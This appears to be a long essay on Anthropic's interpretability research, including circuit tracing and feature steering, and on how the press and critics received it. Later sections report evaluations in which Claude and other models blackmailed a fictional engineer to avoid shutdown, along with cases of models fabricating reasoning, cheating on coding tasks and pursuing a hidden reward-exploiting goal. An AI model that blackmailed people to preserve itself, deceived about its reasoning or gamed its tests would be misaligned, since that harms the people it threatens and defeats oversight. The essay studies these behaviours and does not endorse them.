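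### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May, about two weeks before the paper, Casper had published ten predictions about what it would contain, each with a probability. The full list survives in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a site where people bet on future events. In plainer words, the predictions were these:

| Prediction | Probability | Fulfilled |
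|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates the features and find it coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers steer the model with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Attaching the autoencoder removes abilities outside its training data | 20% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in that data | 25% | No |
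| Researchers find and fix a new fault that wasn't in that data | 5% | No |
| The autoencoder detects anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | No |
| Researchers make the model more robust by training it against disturbed features | 10% | No |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not just those that look easy | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and −p points for each one it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned to that prediction. The paper fulfilled the first three, which added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20. The other seven subtracted 1.00 in total, so the score was −0.74. Since every prediction subtracts its probability and each success adds 1, the score equals the number of successes, 3, minus the number Casper had expected, 3.74.

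The result is only mildly disappointing, because if the last seven predictions were independent, his own probabilities gave about a one in three chance that the paper would fulfil none of them. He pointed out that the paper had fulfilled all the predictions he thought likely and none of those he thought unlikely.

The kinds of prediction that failed are more informative than the score. The first three require only good examples. Most of the other seven require a result that is useful in practice and at least as good as what engineers can already do by simpler means. Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said that Anthropic had again searched where it was easiest to see. He wanted researchers to start from a list of changes chosen by somebody else and then try to make them with an autoencoder.

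The paper includes one small comparison with a simpler method. In seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, the team also tried steering with a direction computed from differences in the model's activity on one or two contrasting examples. This worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. But choosing cases where features had succeeded favored features, and the team noted that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples.

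### The charge of safety-washing and the replies

Casper was "beginning to be concerned" that safety-washing explained Anthropic's recent interpretability research better than practical safety work did. His evidence was that the company justified the research by its benefits for safety, promoted each paper heavily, didn't submit its work to peer review and had yet to show a practical use. He also complained that the paper made sweeping statements, and he partly blamed this kind of publicity for the investors' claim about the black box.

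He was right that Anthropic hadn't shown a practical use. Anthropic acknowledged this in its announcement, writing that it still needed to show that the safety features "can actually be used to improve safety". This admission counts against the charge about motive, because a company that mainly wanted to look safe would have had little reason to tell the public on launch day that the safety benefit was unproven. Still, the announcement gives much more space to possible benefits, and a hurried reader could easily miss the admission.

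One of several people who replied to Casper's post thought it was important to know whether the method worked on large models at all, since beforehand there were plausible arguments either way. The commenter added that independent researchers could run many of the other experiments but not this one, because only the company had the model and the computing power. This is a strong reply, and it explains why a paper could be worth publishing despite failing seven of Casper's ten tests. The commenter also thought that sharing eye-catching results "seems important for building excitement for interpretability research".

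Others thought there was already too much excitement. One argued that overrating this field is especially bad because one of its main aims is to test for subtle and dangerous failures. People who trust such a test too much may release a model they should have held back. Another, who disliked the enthusiasm on Twitter, had looked at the feature for dangerous AI. Some texts that activated it only weakly were plainly about dangerous AI, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology other than their own. If this is common, an alarm that goes off only at high activation would miss real cases. The commenter had chosen the example by hand and hadn't read the paper closely, so it does little more than justify a proper test.

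A forum reader who selected the post for wider attention called mechanistic interpretability "one of the most accessible/hottest" technical paths into AI safety. This was one person's impression, which they gave as a reason to keep repeating that the research wasn't yet useful in practice.

### Steering against social bias

The commenter who had defended the scaling experiment was prepared to side with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was. Five months later, Anthropic published some tests in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). It turned 29 features related to social bias and politics up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the results with standard multiple-choice tests of bias and general knowledge.

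Steering between −5 and 5 on the researchers' scale left Claude's general knowledge largely unaffected, but its scores fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features. If the scale matches the one in the May paper, the setting of 10 that made Claude say it was the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside this range.

Within the range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3% without making Claude less accurate on the bias test. Bias about age fell by 17% and bias about disability by 7%. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias in all nine categories tested, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy.

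Other results were harder to predict. Increasing a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, possibly because a model that focuses on gender gives answers that the test counts as biased. A feature for opposition to abortion increased Claude's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. The researchers had labelled features by the texts that activated them, and concluded that these labels don't reliably predict the effects of steering.

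Anthropic concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make specific changes to a model's output, although Golden Gate Claude had made it look as though each concept could be adjusted without changing anything else. Anthropic also tried ordinary written instructions on the questions about abortion and immigration, and in limited experiments they were about as well targeted as steering.

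Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results, which bear on Casper's suspicion at least as much as the May publicity does. They also addressed part of his complaint, since Anthropic had now tried steering on a practical problem and measured the damage. But they didn't show interpretability beating simpler methods, which was his main demand.

Casper's list got a second test on Manifold, where people bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by late May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The question resolved "no" on 2 June 2025. Three items were done before the betting began, so a "yes" required five of the seven hard ones within a year. The person who ran the question didn't check the items one by one in public, but presumed that the target hadn't been met and gave others a few days to object before closing it.

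## Circuit tracing and Dario Amodei's call for interpretability, 2025

Anthropic's steering tests had shown that a feature's label doesn't reliably predict what the feature does. Researchers have to follow the feature's influence through the model to find out, and on 27 March 2025 the company published two papers on a method for this, called circuit tracing. In April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the results in an essay urging scientists, rival companies and governments to support interpretability. In May two well-known AI safety researchers published doubts, one about the whole approach and the other about how much to expect from it.

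### A copy that researchers can read

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity at one point into features, but it doesn't show how those features lead to features further on. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building a partial copy of the model out of features.

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information from one word to another, and a block of neurons processes the information at each word. The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the neurons' output using features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the approximated output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features.

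As with the autoencoders, training rewarded accuracy and sparsity together, but the penalty for using features had a new form:

λ Σ tanh(c‖Wᵢ‖aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the combined length of the vectors that one unit of it adds to the layers' outputs, and λ and c are constants the researchers set. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however active it is. In the three-neuron example from the first section, if c is large, the penalty is about 2λ for the explanation with two features and about 3λ for the one with three. The new penalty therefore comes much closer to counting features than the 2024 study's penalty, which kept rising with activity.

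The team substituted the transcoder for the neurons and called the result a replacement model. On a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. Even so, 50% agreement is a weak basis for conclusions about the original.

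The researchers therefore corrected the copy separately for each prompt they studied. They took the attention patterns from the original model and, wherever the transcoder's output was off, added the difference back as an "error node". These corrections make the copy's output exactly match the original's, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the copy may still reach that output in a different way from the original.

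### Drawing influence as a graph

Within the corrected copy, the researchers calculate one feature's influence on another by multiplying the first feature's activity by a weight that combines all the direct routes to the second. They draw each result as an arrow. The values of the arrows pointing to a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total is high enough.

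In an example with invented numbers for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 2 towards a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and a third feature has an activity of 1 and a weight of −1. Multiplying each activity by its weight gives arrows worth 6, 3 and −1, so "say Austin" receives 8, mostly from "Texas". The real graph for this prompt had the same general shape, with "Dallas" leading to "Texas" and "Texas" leading to "Austin", but it also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

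Real graphs are far bigger. About a hundred features are active on each word or word fragment, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes about nine in ten nodes but loses about a fifth of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows remain, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the groups.

The graph describes the copy, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original. When they turned down the Texas features in Claude and turned up the California features, Claude output "Sacramento". Across many pairs of features, the graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers away.

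### How Claude found a rhyme for "grab it"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the best-known example, Claude was given the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The researchers had expected improvisation, with Claude writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. The graph suggested a different order of events:

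1. The "it" in "grab it" activates features for words with a similar ending.
2. At the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line, those features activate others for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features activate a "say rabbit" feature, and Claude writes the word.

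The team then interfered with each stage. When they turned down the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they turned down the rhyming feature instead, TIME reported, the line ended in "jaguar". In 25 other poems, the researchers turned on the features for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changing the planned word worked only at the line break.

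This is strong evidence that Claude chose the rhyme early and that the choice shaped the rest of the line. It doesn't show that Claude always works this way. The team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they looked at. In the rest, either Claude hadn't planned a word or the transcoder had missed the plan.

### Inventing a calculation

Another example bears more directly on safety. The researchers asked Claude to solve a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out working in which the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. According to the graph, it had taken the 4 from the hint, noticed that a multiplication by 5 was coming and worked backwards. When the researchers changed the hint, the working changed to fit.

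Without a hint, Claude gave an answer and said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the team couldn't rule out one that their method had missed. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude did find the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the hint was.

A model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer, and circuit tracing can sometimes reveal the difference. Lindsey and colleagues noted that they already had a good idea of what they would find, which made the task easier than a real audit.

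The same was true of an experiment on a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that companies use in training, and not to reveal that it did so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, even when the question was unrelated to the flaws. When the team presented the same questions outside a conversation, the feature was active on only one. One of the model's odd habits was to follow a poem with a verse about having written it. Turning down this feature and several related ones cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to about 12%.

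### A quarter of prompts, and hours for each

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model did. The team called them existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a particular case but doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

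The graphs' biggest gap is attention. They show what information moved from one word to another, but not why. For example, Claude correctly chose B, for 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic later extended the method to attention, but many questions remain open. Error nodes are another limitation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a scrambled request for malicious software, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the source of its refusal.

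The work is also slow. In its announcement, Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours for a prompt of only "tens of words". Reasoning models write thousands of words on a single hard problem. The second paper gives a more optimistic estimate, that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours when the method works. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each useful explanation takes four to eight hours, before any checking.

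The researchers saw a path to auditing models for deception but warned against "exaggerating our methods' readiness". They thought there was a "very significant likelihood" that their current method would miss the important part, so finding nothing would be only slight evidence that a model was safe.

### What the coverage included

Fortune published Kahn's (2025) *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* online on the day of the release. Kahn reported the researchers' claim of a fundamental breakthrough, then used the word "breakthrough" in his own voice. TIME also covered the papers. IBM published *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* on its news pages. The article quotes one of IBM's own scientists at length and ends with advertisements for the company's AI governance products. The longest treatment came in January 2026, when MIT Technology Review's *10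 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) included a feature called "The new biologists".

Journalists reported the rabbit example accurately, but several made mistakes elsewhere. IBM merged the two cosine experiments, reporting that Claude adjusted its working to fit the hint and also did no computation. In the paper, the case with the hint is interesting because Claude did compute something, working backwards from the hint. Kahn wrote that Claude made up its working on an easier question, though the paper's example was the same hard cosine. MIT Technology Review described a sparse autoencoder as a second model that responds to prompts much as the original does. That roughly describes the replacement model, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations and can't respond to prompts. IBM also wrote that researchers were watching Claude's processes "in real time", although it said later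 in the same article that a short prompt can take hours to trace.

All the articles connected the work with safety. Kahn's had the most practical list, including auditing, better guardrails, fewer false answers and control of AI agents. He also thought businesses might use the models more if they understood them. In TIME, Chris Olah hoped for a complete account of a model's algorithms that could help determine whether it was safe and when it was lying. He also hoped talking about mechanisms would calm the argument between people who believe models understand as humans do and people who see only fancy autocomplete.

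The articles also reported limits. Kahn ended with several, including that the method leaves out attention and takes hours of expert work. TIME quoted the company's admission that the tool captured only a fraction of the computation, although it had earlier described the tool as showing Claude's activity "in perfect HD". None of the four articles gave the figure of one prompt in four. Readers would have learned more from that figure than from any of the others, because a person who reads about a few successes, such as the rabbit and the cosine, can't tell how many failures went unpublished.

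The coverage was weakest on other safety work, even though Anthropic's announcement listed real-time monitoring, improvements to the model's character and "the science of alignment" as approaches the company was also investing in. Kahn and TIME left out all three, and IBM mentioned only its own research on reliability. The exception was MIT Technology Review, whose feature gave almost as much space to reading models' written reasoning as to circuits. It also covered experiments in which training a model to write insecure code turned it into what one researcher called "a cartoon villain".

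### Microscopes, biology and brain scans

Lindsey and colleagues likened training to evolution, features to cells and their graphs to a wiring diagram of the brain. They called their tool a microscope, and reporters repeated the word. Waters (2025) used it three weeks later in the headline *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*. Kahn compared the tool to an fMRI scan instead, and TIME called the field a kind of neuroscience. Joshua Batson, who worked on both papers, told MIT Technology Review that the work was "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike maths or physics.

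The comparison with biology is fair in one important way, because a naturalist can describe a single animal carefully without a theory of all animals. The team defended its case studies on the same grounds, but also warned that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

"Microscope" is more misleading, because a microscope shows the specimen itself, while the graph shows a corrected copy of the model that researchers then have to check against the original. Comparing circuit tracing to a medical scan suggests that its error rates were known, but nobody knew them. Talk of natural history also makes it sound as if models are hard to understand by nature, although companies choose how to build them. Dan Mossing, a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that his team was working on a model that would be easier to understand from the start. It would be much less efficient, and he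 wasn't sure it would work.

The image became more dramatic as it spread. MIT Technology Review described scientists studying models as if they were aliens, "city-size xenomorphs" that had appeared among us. A trade site relayed the story under TechSpot's headline, *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. This may help recruitment, because a scientist with no interest in AI safety might still want to study a strange new organism. Christopher Potts had hoped to attract colleagues of roughly that kind.

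### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei appealed directly to academics to work on interpretability, saying that it "has the flavor of basic science" and that much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. He said neuroscientists in particular should consider it, because data is much easier to collect from artificial neurons than from a brain.

Amodei argued mainly that interpretability research was urgent. Developers grow AI systems more than they build them, he wrote, so they can't predict what the systems will do or rule out that one is deceptive. He compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. He also wrote that nobody had caught a model thinking power-hungry thoughts in a realistic setting, so people were left arguing over theory that some found convincing and others ridiculous. He argued that a method for reading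 a model's thoughts would settle such arguments and might also let developers block every jailbreak systematically. He gave commercial reasons too, since the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions and they can't explain those made by a model nobody understands.

Amodei thought that recent results, especially the circuits, had put the field "on the verge" of success. He would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a check-up that would probably find tendencies to lie or seek power along with many other faults. The danger was that powerful AI would arrive before this tool did. He thought systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how they worked. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems"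 by 2027.

Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so by Amodei's own forecast the scan would probably arrive years after the systems it was needed for. The 2027 goal was at least three years earlier than that range. It is best read as a target for his staff, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken it as a prediction.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but about two-thirds of those were dead. He didn't present the set as complete, adding that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

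He asked several groups for help:

- Researchers in companies, universities and non-profit organisations should work on interpretability themselves. Anthropic had jobs open.
- Google DeepMind and OpenAI should put more resources into it. If they didn't, Anthropic would try to turn its lead into a commercial advantage.
- Governments should require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. They shouldn't yet require the tests themselves, because nobody could say what such a law should demand.
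- The United States should restrict exports of AI chips to China. A lead of one or two years would let democracies "spend" some of it on getting interpretability ready.

Anthropic said that it was also investing in interpretability start-ups. At the end of May, Anthropic (2025) released its circuit-tracing tools for use on models that anyone can download, along with a website where people could make their own graphs. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project. In July the US government's AI Action Plan also recommended investment in interpretability, though nobody has shown that the essay was the reason.

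Amodei argued for some regulation using the same kind of good news about interpretability that Andreessen Horowitz had used to argue against it. This is a small case of spillover into governance, though he had long favoured export controls and said that all his proposals were good ideas anyway. Interpretability was the only line of research he asked anyone to join. He mentioned training methods as the treatment that would follow an interpretability scan, and he dismissed behavioural tests for deception as unreliable.

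The argument also depends on Amodei's opening claim that people can steer AI's progress but not stop it. Someone who rejects that claim will ask why a company that finds it unacceptable to release such systems without understanding them doesn't wait until interpretability tools can examine them. Amodei answers that only a country with a clear lead can pause, and he argues that export controls on chips would help preserve that lead.

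### Two kinds of doubt

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied on 15 May in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). He and Hiscott argued that years of effort had "failed to provide insight into AI behavior", and blamed a flawed assumption underlying mechanistic interpretability.

This criticism goes too far when applied to the circuit papers, because the rabbit experiments did give some insight into why Claude wrote what it wrote. But the papers also contain good evidence for a milder version of it. Lindsey and colleagues called the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding. It seemed that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully, and a graph that size would not explain much. Defenders can reply that better tools will find simpler descriptions,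 but in 2025 nobody could show which side was right.

The two published versions of the article differ on a point of fact. The version on the website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that ran it, says that Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. The newsletter version says that the company was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The newsletter exaggerated disappointment with one tool into a retreat from the field. This was exaggeration by critics, similar to what Stephen Casper had complained about in Anthropic's publicity. Both versions state that the public and policymakers tend to assume that interpretability would be a good thing. That is probably true, and it would be a sign of the field's prestige, but the claim rests on two critics' impression rather than a survey.

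Neel Nanda raised a different objection in May 2025, arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI and that no other method will either. Lindsey and colleagues' own warning about missed problems supports his claim about interpretability, which contradicts Anthropic's goal for 2027. His claim about other methods matters just as much for the rest of the field, because it would mean that researchers have no reliable method to replace interpretability.

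If Nanda is right, developers need several imperfect methods at once. Suppose a behavioural test misses 30% of deceptive models and an inspection of their internals misses 40%. If the two methods fail independently, only 12% of deceptive models get past both. If the inspection misses every model that the test misses, 30% get past both and the inspection adds nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why an independent method can be worth having even when it is the weaker one.

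By the time he spoke to MIT Technology Review, Nanda thought the excitement about fully explaining models had ebbed. "I don't think it has gone super well," he said, though he remained upbeat about what researchers could do without understanding every detail, and his team shifted its priorities in that direction. He gave the example of a simulated task in which Google's model Gemini seemed to stop people from turning it off. His team used several interpretability tools and concluded that Gemini was confused about which instruction mattered more. They then ran a behavioural test, which is the easiest part of the evidence to check. They told Gemini plainly that allowing the shutdown came first, and it allowed the shutdown.

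Nanda also objected that Anthropic was learning only about its clone models, not the models people use. This is a serious problem for any graph that nobody has tested on the original model. It is less serious for the rabbit example, because the researchers changed Claude itself and the line changed as they had predicted.

### One of ten breakthroughs

On 12 January 2026, mechanistic interpretability appeared on MIT Technology Review's annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The magazine's editorial team chooses the list after months of reporting, according to its press release (MIT Technology Review, 2026), so the list is good evidence of informed journalists' views but little evidence of scientists' views. Inclusion isn't exactly praise, since the editors pick technologies that may change the world "for better or worse", and that year's list also included AI companions and the genetic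 scoring of embryos. The press release named five of the ten technologies as examples, and interpretability wasn't one of them.

The entry names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the circuit graphs. It credits Anthropic with building a "microscope" in 2024 that picked out features for Michael Jordan and the Golden Gate Bridge, and with tracing whole paths from prompt to response in 2025. It credits OpenAI and Google DeepMind with using similar techniques to explain unexpected behaviour, such as models that seem to deceive people. It also says researchers disagree about how far such methods can go, because some think the models are too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully.

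Under the same heading, the entry describes chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning. This is a separate safety agenda that doesn't require features or graphs. At OpenAI, a second language model reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. This monitor caught one model cheating on coding tasks, sometimes by deleting broken code instead of fixing it. The researchers then changed the model's training to make cheating harder. This was a clearer practical success than anything the entry credits to circuit tracing.

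The cosine experiment suggests caution about relying on a model's written reasoning, since Claude partly made up its reasoning there. Bowen Baker, who works on monitoring such reasoning at OpenAI, thought it was good enough if the aim was only to catch bad behaviour. He and others worried more that future training would make the reasoning too terse for people to read.

Sharing the heading helped reasoning monitoring reach readers who might never have heard of it otherwise, but it was presented to them as a part of interpretability. The magazine isn't solely to blame for blurring the distinction, since Baker himself had called written reasoning an "awesome interpretability feature". The entry also never mentions AI safety by name. It gives hallucinations, guardrails and deception as reasons to look inside a model, without mentioning that a wider field works on the same problems by other means.

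## The blackmail experiments as a competing image of safety research

The safety result that most people heard about in 2025 was probably a behavioural test, although magazine editors put interpretability on a list of breakthroughs. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and disclosed that the model had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in testing. There seems to be no count comparing coverage of this result with coverage of the Golden Gate Bridge and rhyming rabbit interpretability results. But the blackmail story spread well beyond the technology press, and in November it reached "60 Minutes", one of the best-known news programmes on American television.

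### The engineer's affair

Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, a 120-page safety report. In the passage Willison quoted on his blog, the testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, the testers also told Claude "to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals".

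Claude often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs when the emails said the new system shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied it didn't. Earlier Claude models attempted blackmail less often.

The testers had built the scenario to make blackmail tempting. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, explained that the model had to choose between accepting deactivation and using manipulation to survive. The 84% is therefore the blackmail rate in one artificial situation, not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail somebody in a real office. Fortune (2025) described the test as "fictional and highly contrived" but still informative, because it showed that the model could arrive at an unethical strategy by reasoning when it had survival-like goals and no ethical way to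 achieve them.

In June Anthropic published a larger study, which tested 16 models from several developers. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the first result had attracted "a lot of media attention" and that the company was now emphasising that the problem wasn't unique to its own models. In one scenario, an executive called Kyle was about to shut the AI system down, and the system could read about his affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Grok 3 Beta's written reasoning described the plan as "risky and unethical" but still recommended it.

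The 84% and 96% rates came from different scenarios, so the rise doesn't mean that Claude had got worse. The similar rates across companies make it unlikely that a mistake peculiar to Anthropic caused the blackmail. But every model faced the same contrived choice, so the similarity doesn't make the test more realistic.

### Frightening or transparent

Goldman collected phrases from the headlines, which said the model "will scheme", "resorted to blackmail" and had the "ability to deceive". PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline and then told readers that the number "requires context". Most articles likewise explained that the company and the emails were fictional, but somebody who saw only the headline wouldn't have known.

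Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic had placed a model at Level 3 on its four-point risk scale for the first time, meaning "significantly higher risk". Axios explained that the rating was mostly about help with nuclear and biological weapons, but the article put it next to the blackmail, and a hurried reader could also have thought the blackmail was the reason for the rating.

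Some of Goldman's contacts called the disclosures "scary" and "crazy". She called them transparent and wanted the same from every AI company, though she wondered whether transparency had to mean "scaring the public out of their minds". On social media, people attacked Anthropic over the results, and some pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman worried that other companies would see the backlash and disclose less. Her examples of poor disclosure, a late report from Google in March and a missing one from OpenAI in April, came before the blackmail headlines, so they suggest that companies already had reasons to be less open and are not evidence that the backlash made disclosure worse.

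She also quoted Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who said that the people who need this information are a small minority trying to keep track of the technology. The system card was written for that minority, but the wider public heard about it through stories about a scheming machine.

A few weeks later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the blackmail to make a case for interpretability. The column argued that AI companies don't know why their models do what they do, and gave Claude's threat as an example: "The company doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious." It then introduced the word "interpretability", quoted Amodei's essay and a statement from Anthropic about its dedicated research team, and recommended the company's 2024 work on Claude's features. Attention to a behavioural test had spilled over to interpretability research, whereas people in the field usually discuss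 spillover in the opposite direction.

### An interpretability researcher on "60 Minutes"

The "60 Minutes" report on Anthropic, broadcast on 16 November 2025, did have an interpretability researcher, Joshua Batson, explain the blackmail. Batson had worked on both the Golden Gate and circuit-tracing papers. According to the written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the scenario again involved Kyle, the only person who could prevent the shutdown. Claude told him to "cancel the system wipe" within five minutes or it would send evidence of the affair to the entire board.

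Batson's team thought they knew why Claude had resorted to blackmail. They had looked at patterns of activity inside Claude, which CBS compared to neurons firing in a brain. When Claude recognised that it was about to be shut down, they noticed patterns they identified as panic. Batson said that when Claude read about the affair, it saw an opportunity for blackmail.

This is weak evidence. CBS described patterns that appeared at the same time as the behaviour, but no experiment in which the team changed the patterns to see whether the behaviour changed too. "Panic" was the researchers' label, and such labels had proved unreliable in Anthropic's own steering tests. CBS also introduced the blackmail as one of the "unusual behaviors" that Batson's team had investigated. Viewers could easily have concluded that researchers discovered the blackmail by looking inside Claude, although reading the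 emails Claude wrote was enough to find it.

Still, the programme showed more kinds of safety work than any of the coverage of the interpretability papers. Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests new models, talked about biological weapons and about AI acting on its own. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, described trying to give Claude a good character. CBS reported that Anthropic had caught hackers using Claude, and that Congress had passed no law requiring safety tests, which left companies largely to police themselves. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with so few people making the decisions. The programme's main limitation was that nearly all the safety work it showed was Anthropic's.

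CBS also reported that critics suspect Amodei of exaggerating the risks of AI to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Amodei replied that some of his claims "just can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future. Stephen Casper had suspected that the company's interpretability papers also served its image, but by making it look safe.

Fortune (2025) reported the blackmail result again the next day, six months after it first appeared, and correctly attributed it to the May safety report.

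### Turning desperation up and down

Anthropic's interpretability researchers later ran the kind of experiment the broadcast lacked. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it read the stories back and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

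They then gave an early, unreleased version of the same model a set of blackmail scenarios. In one, Claude played an email assistant called Alex, and the company's chief technology officer was hiding an affair. The "desperate" pattern was active while Claude read his pleas to a colleague to keep quiet about it. The pattern became active again as Claude worked on its reply, and peaked when Claude reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail.

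Without interference, this version blackmailed somebody in 22% of runs. Turning up "desperate" raised the rate and turning up "calm" lowered it. Claude wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." when "calm" was turned down. Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large one made Claude tell the entire company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Turning down "nervous" also led to more blackmail.

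This is much better evidence than the broadcast offered, though, as Anthropic pointed out, it doesn't show that Claude feels anything. A related test, which gave Claude impossible programming tasks, produced a result more directly useful for safety. Turning up the "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, someone reading only the text would have had no warning. Anthropic suggested that developers could monitor such patterns as an early warning, but it hadn't shown that this works in practice.

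The Decoder opened its article on the research with the shutdown and the affair. Nearly a year after the system card, the blackmail helped an interpretability paper get attention, much as it had in the Axios column.

### Whether Claude was only playing a part

An obvious objection to the blackmail tests is that the models were acting out a story. An inbox containing an affair, a shutdown and a deadline resembles the setup of a thriller, and in plenty of fiction a threatened machine fights back. On this view, a model trained to predict text simply continued the story, and the test is weak evidence of what it would do with a real person's secrets. Anthropic's July 2026 finding that Claude had recognised the blackmail scenario as a test strengthens the objection.

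Anthropic's explanation of the behaviour's origin also fits the objection. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had traced it to science fiction in the training text. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is less specific. It attributes the behaviour mainly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, and says that later training failed to discourage it. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the later training meant to make Claude behave well used ordinary chat, with no tasks in which the model could take actions such as sending email.

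The emotions study contains a good reply to the objection that Claude was only playing a role in the blackmail test. Anthropic compared a language model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings affect the performance. The helpful assistant that customers talk to is also a character, so role-playing doesn't distinguish the test from normal use. If a model with access to a real email account sends a threat, the victim receives it whether or not the model was acting.

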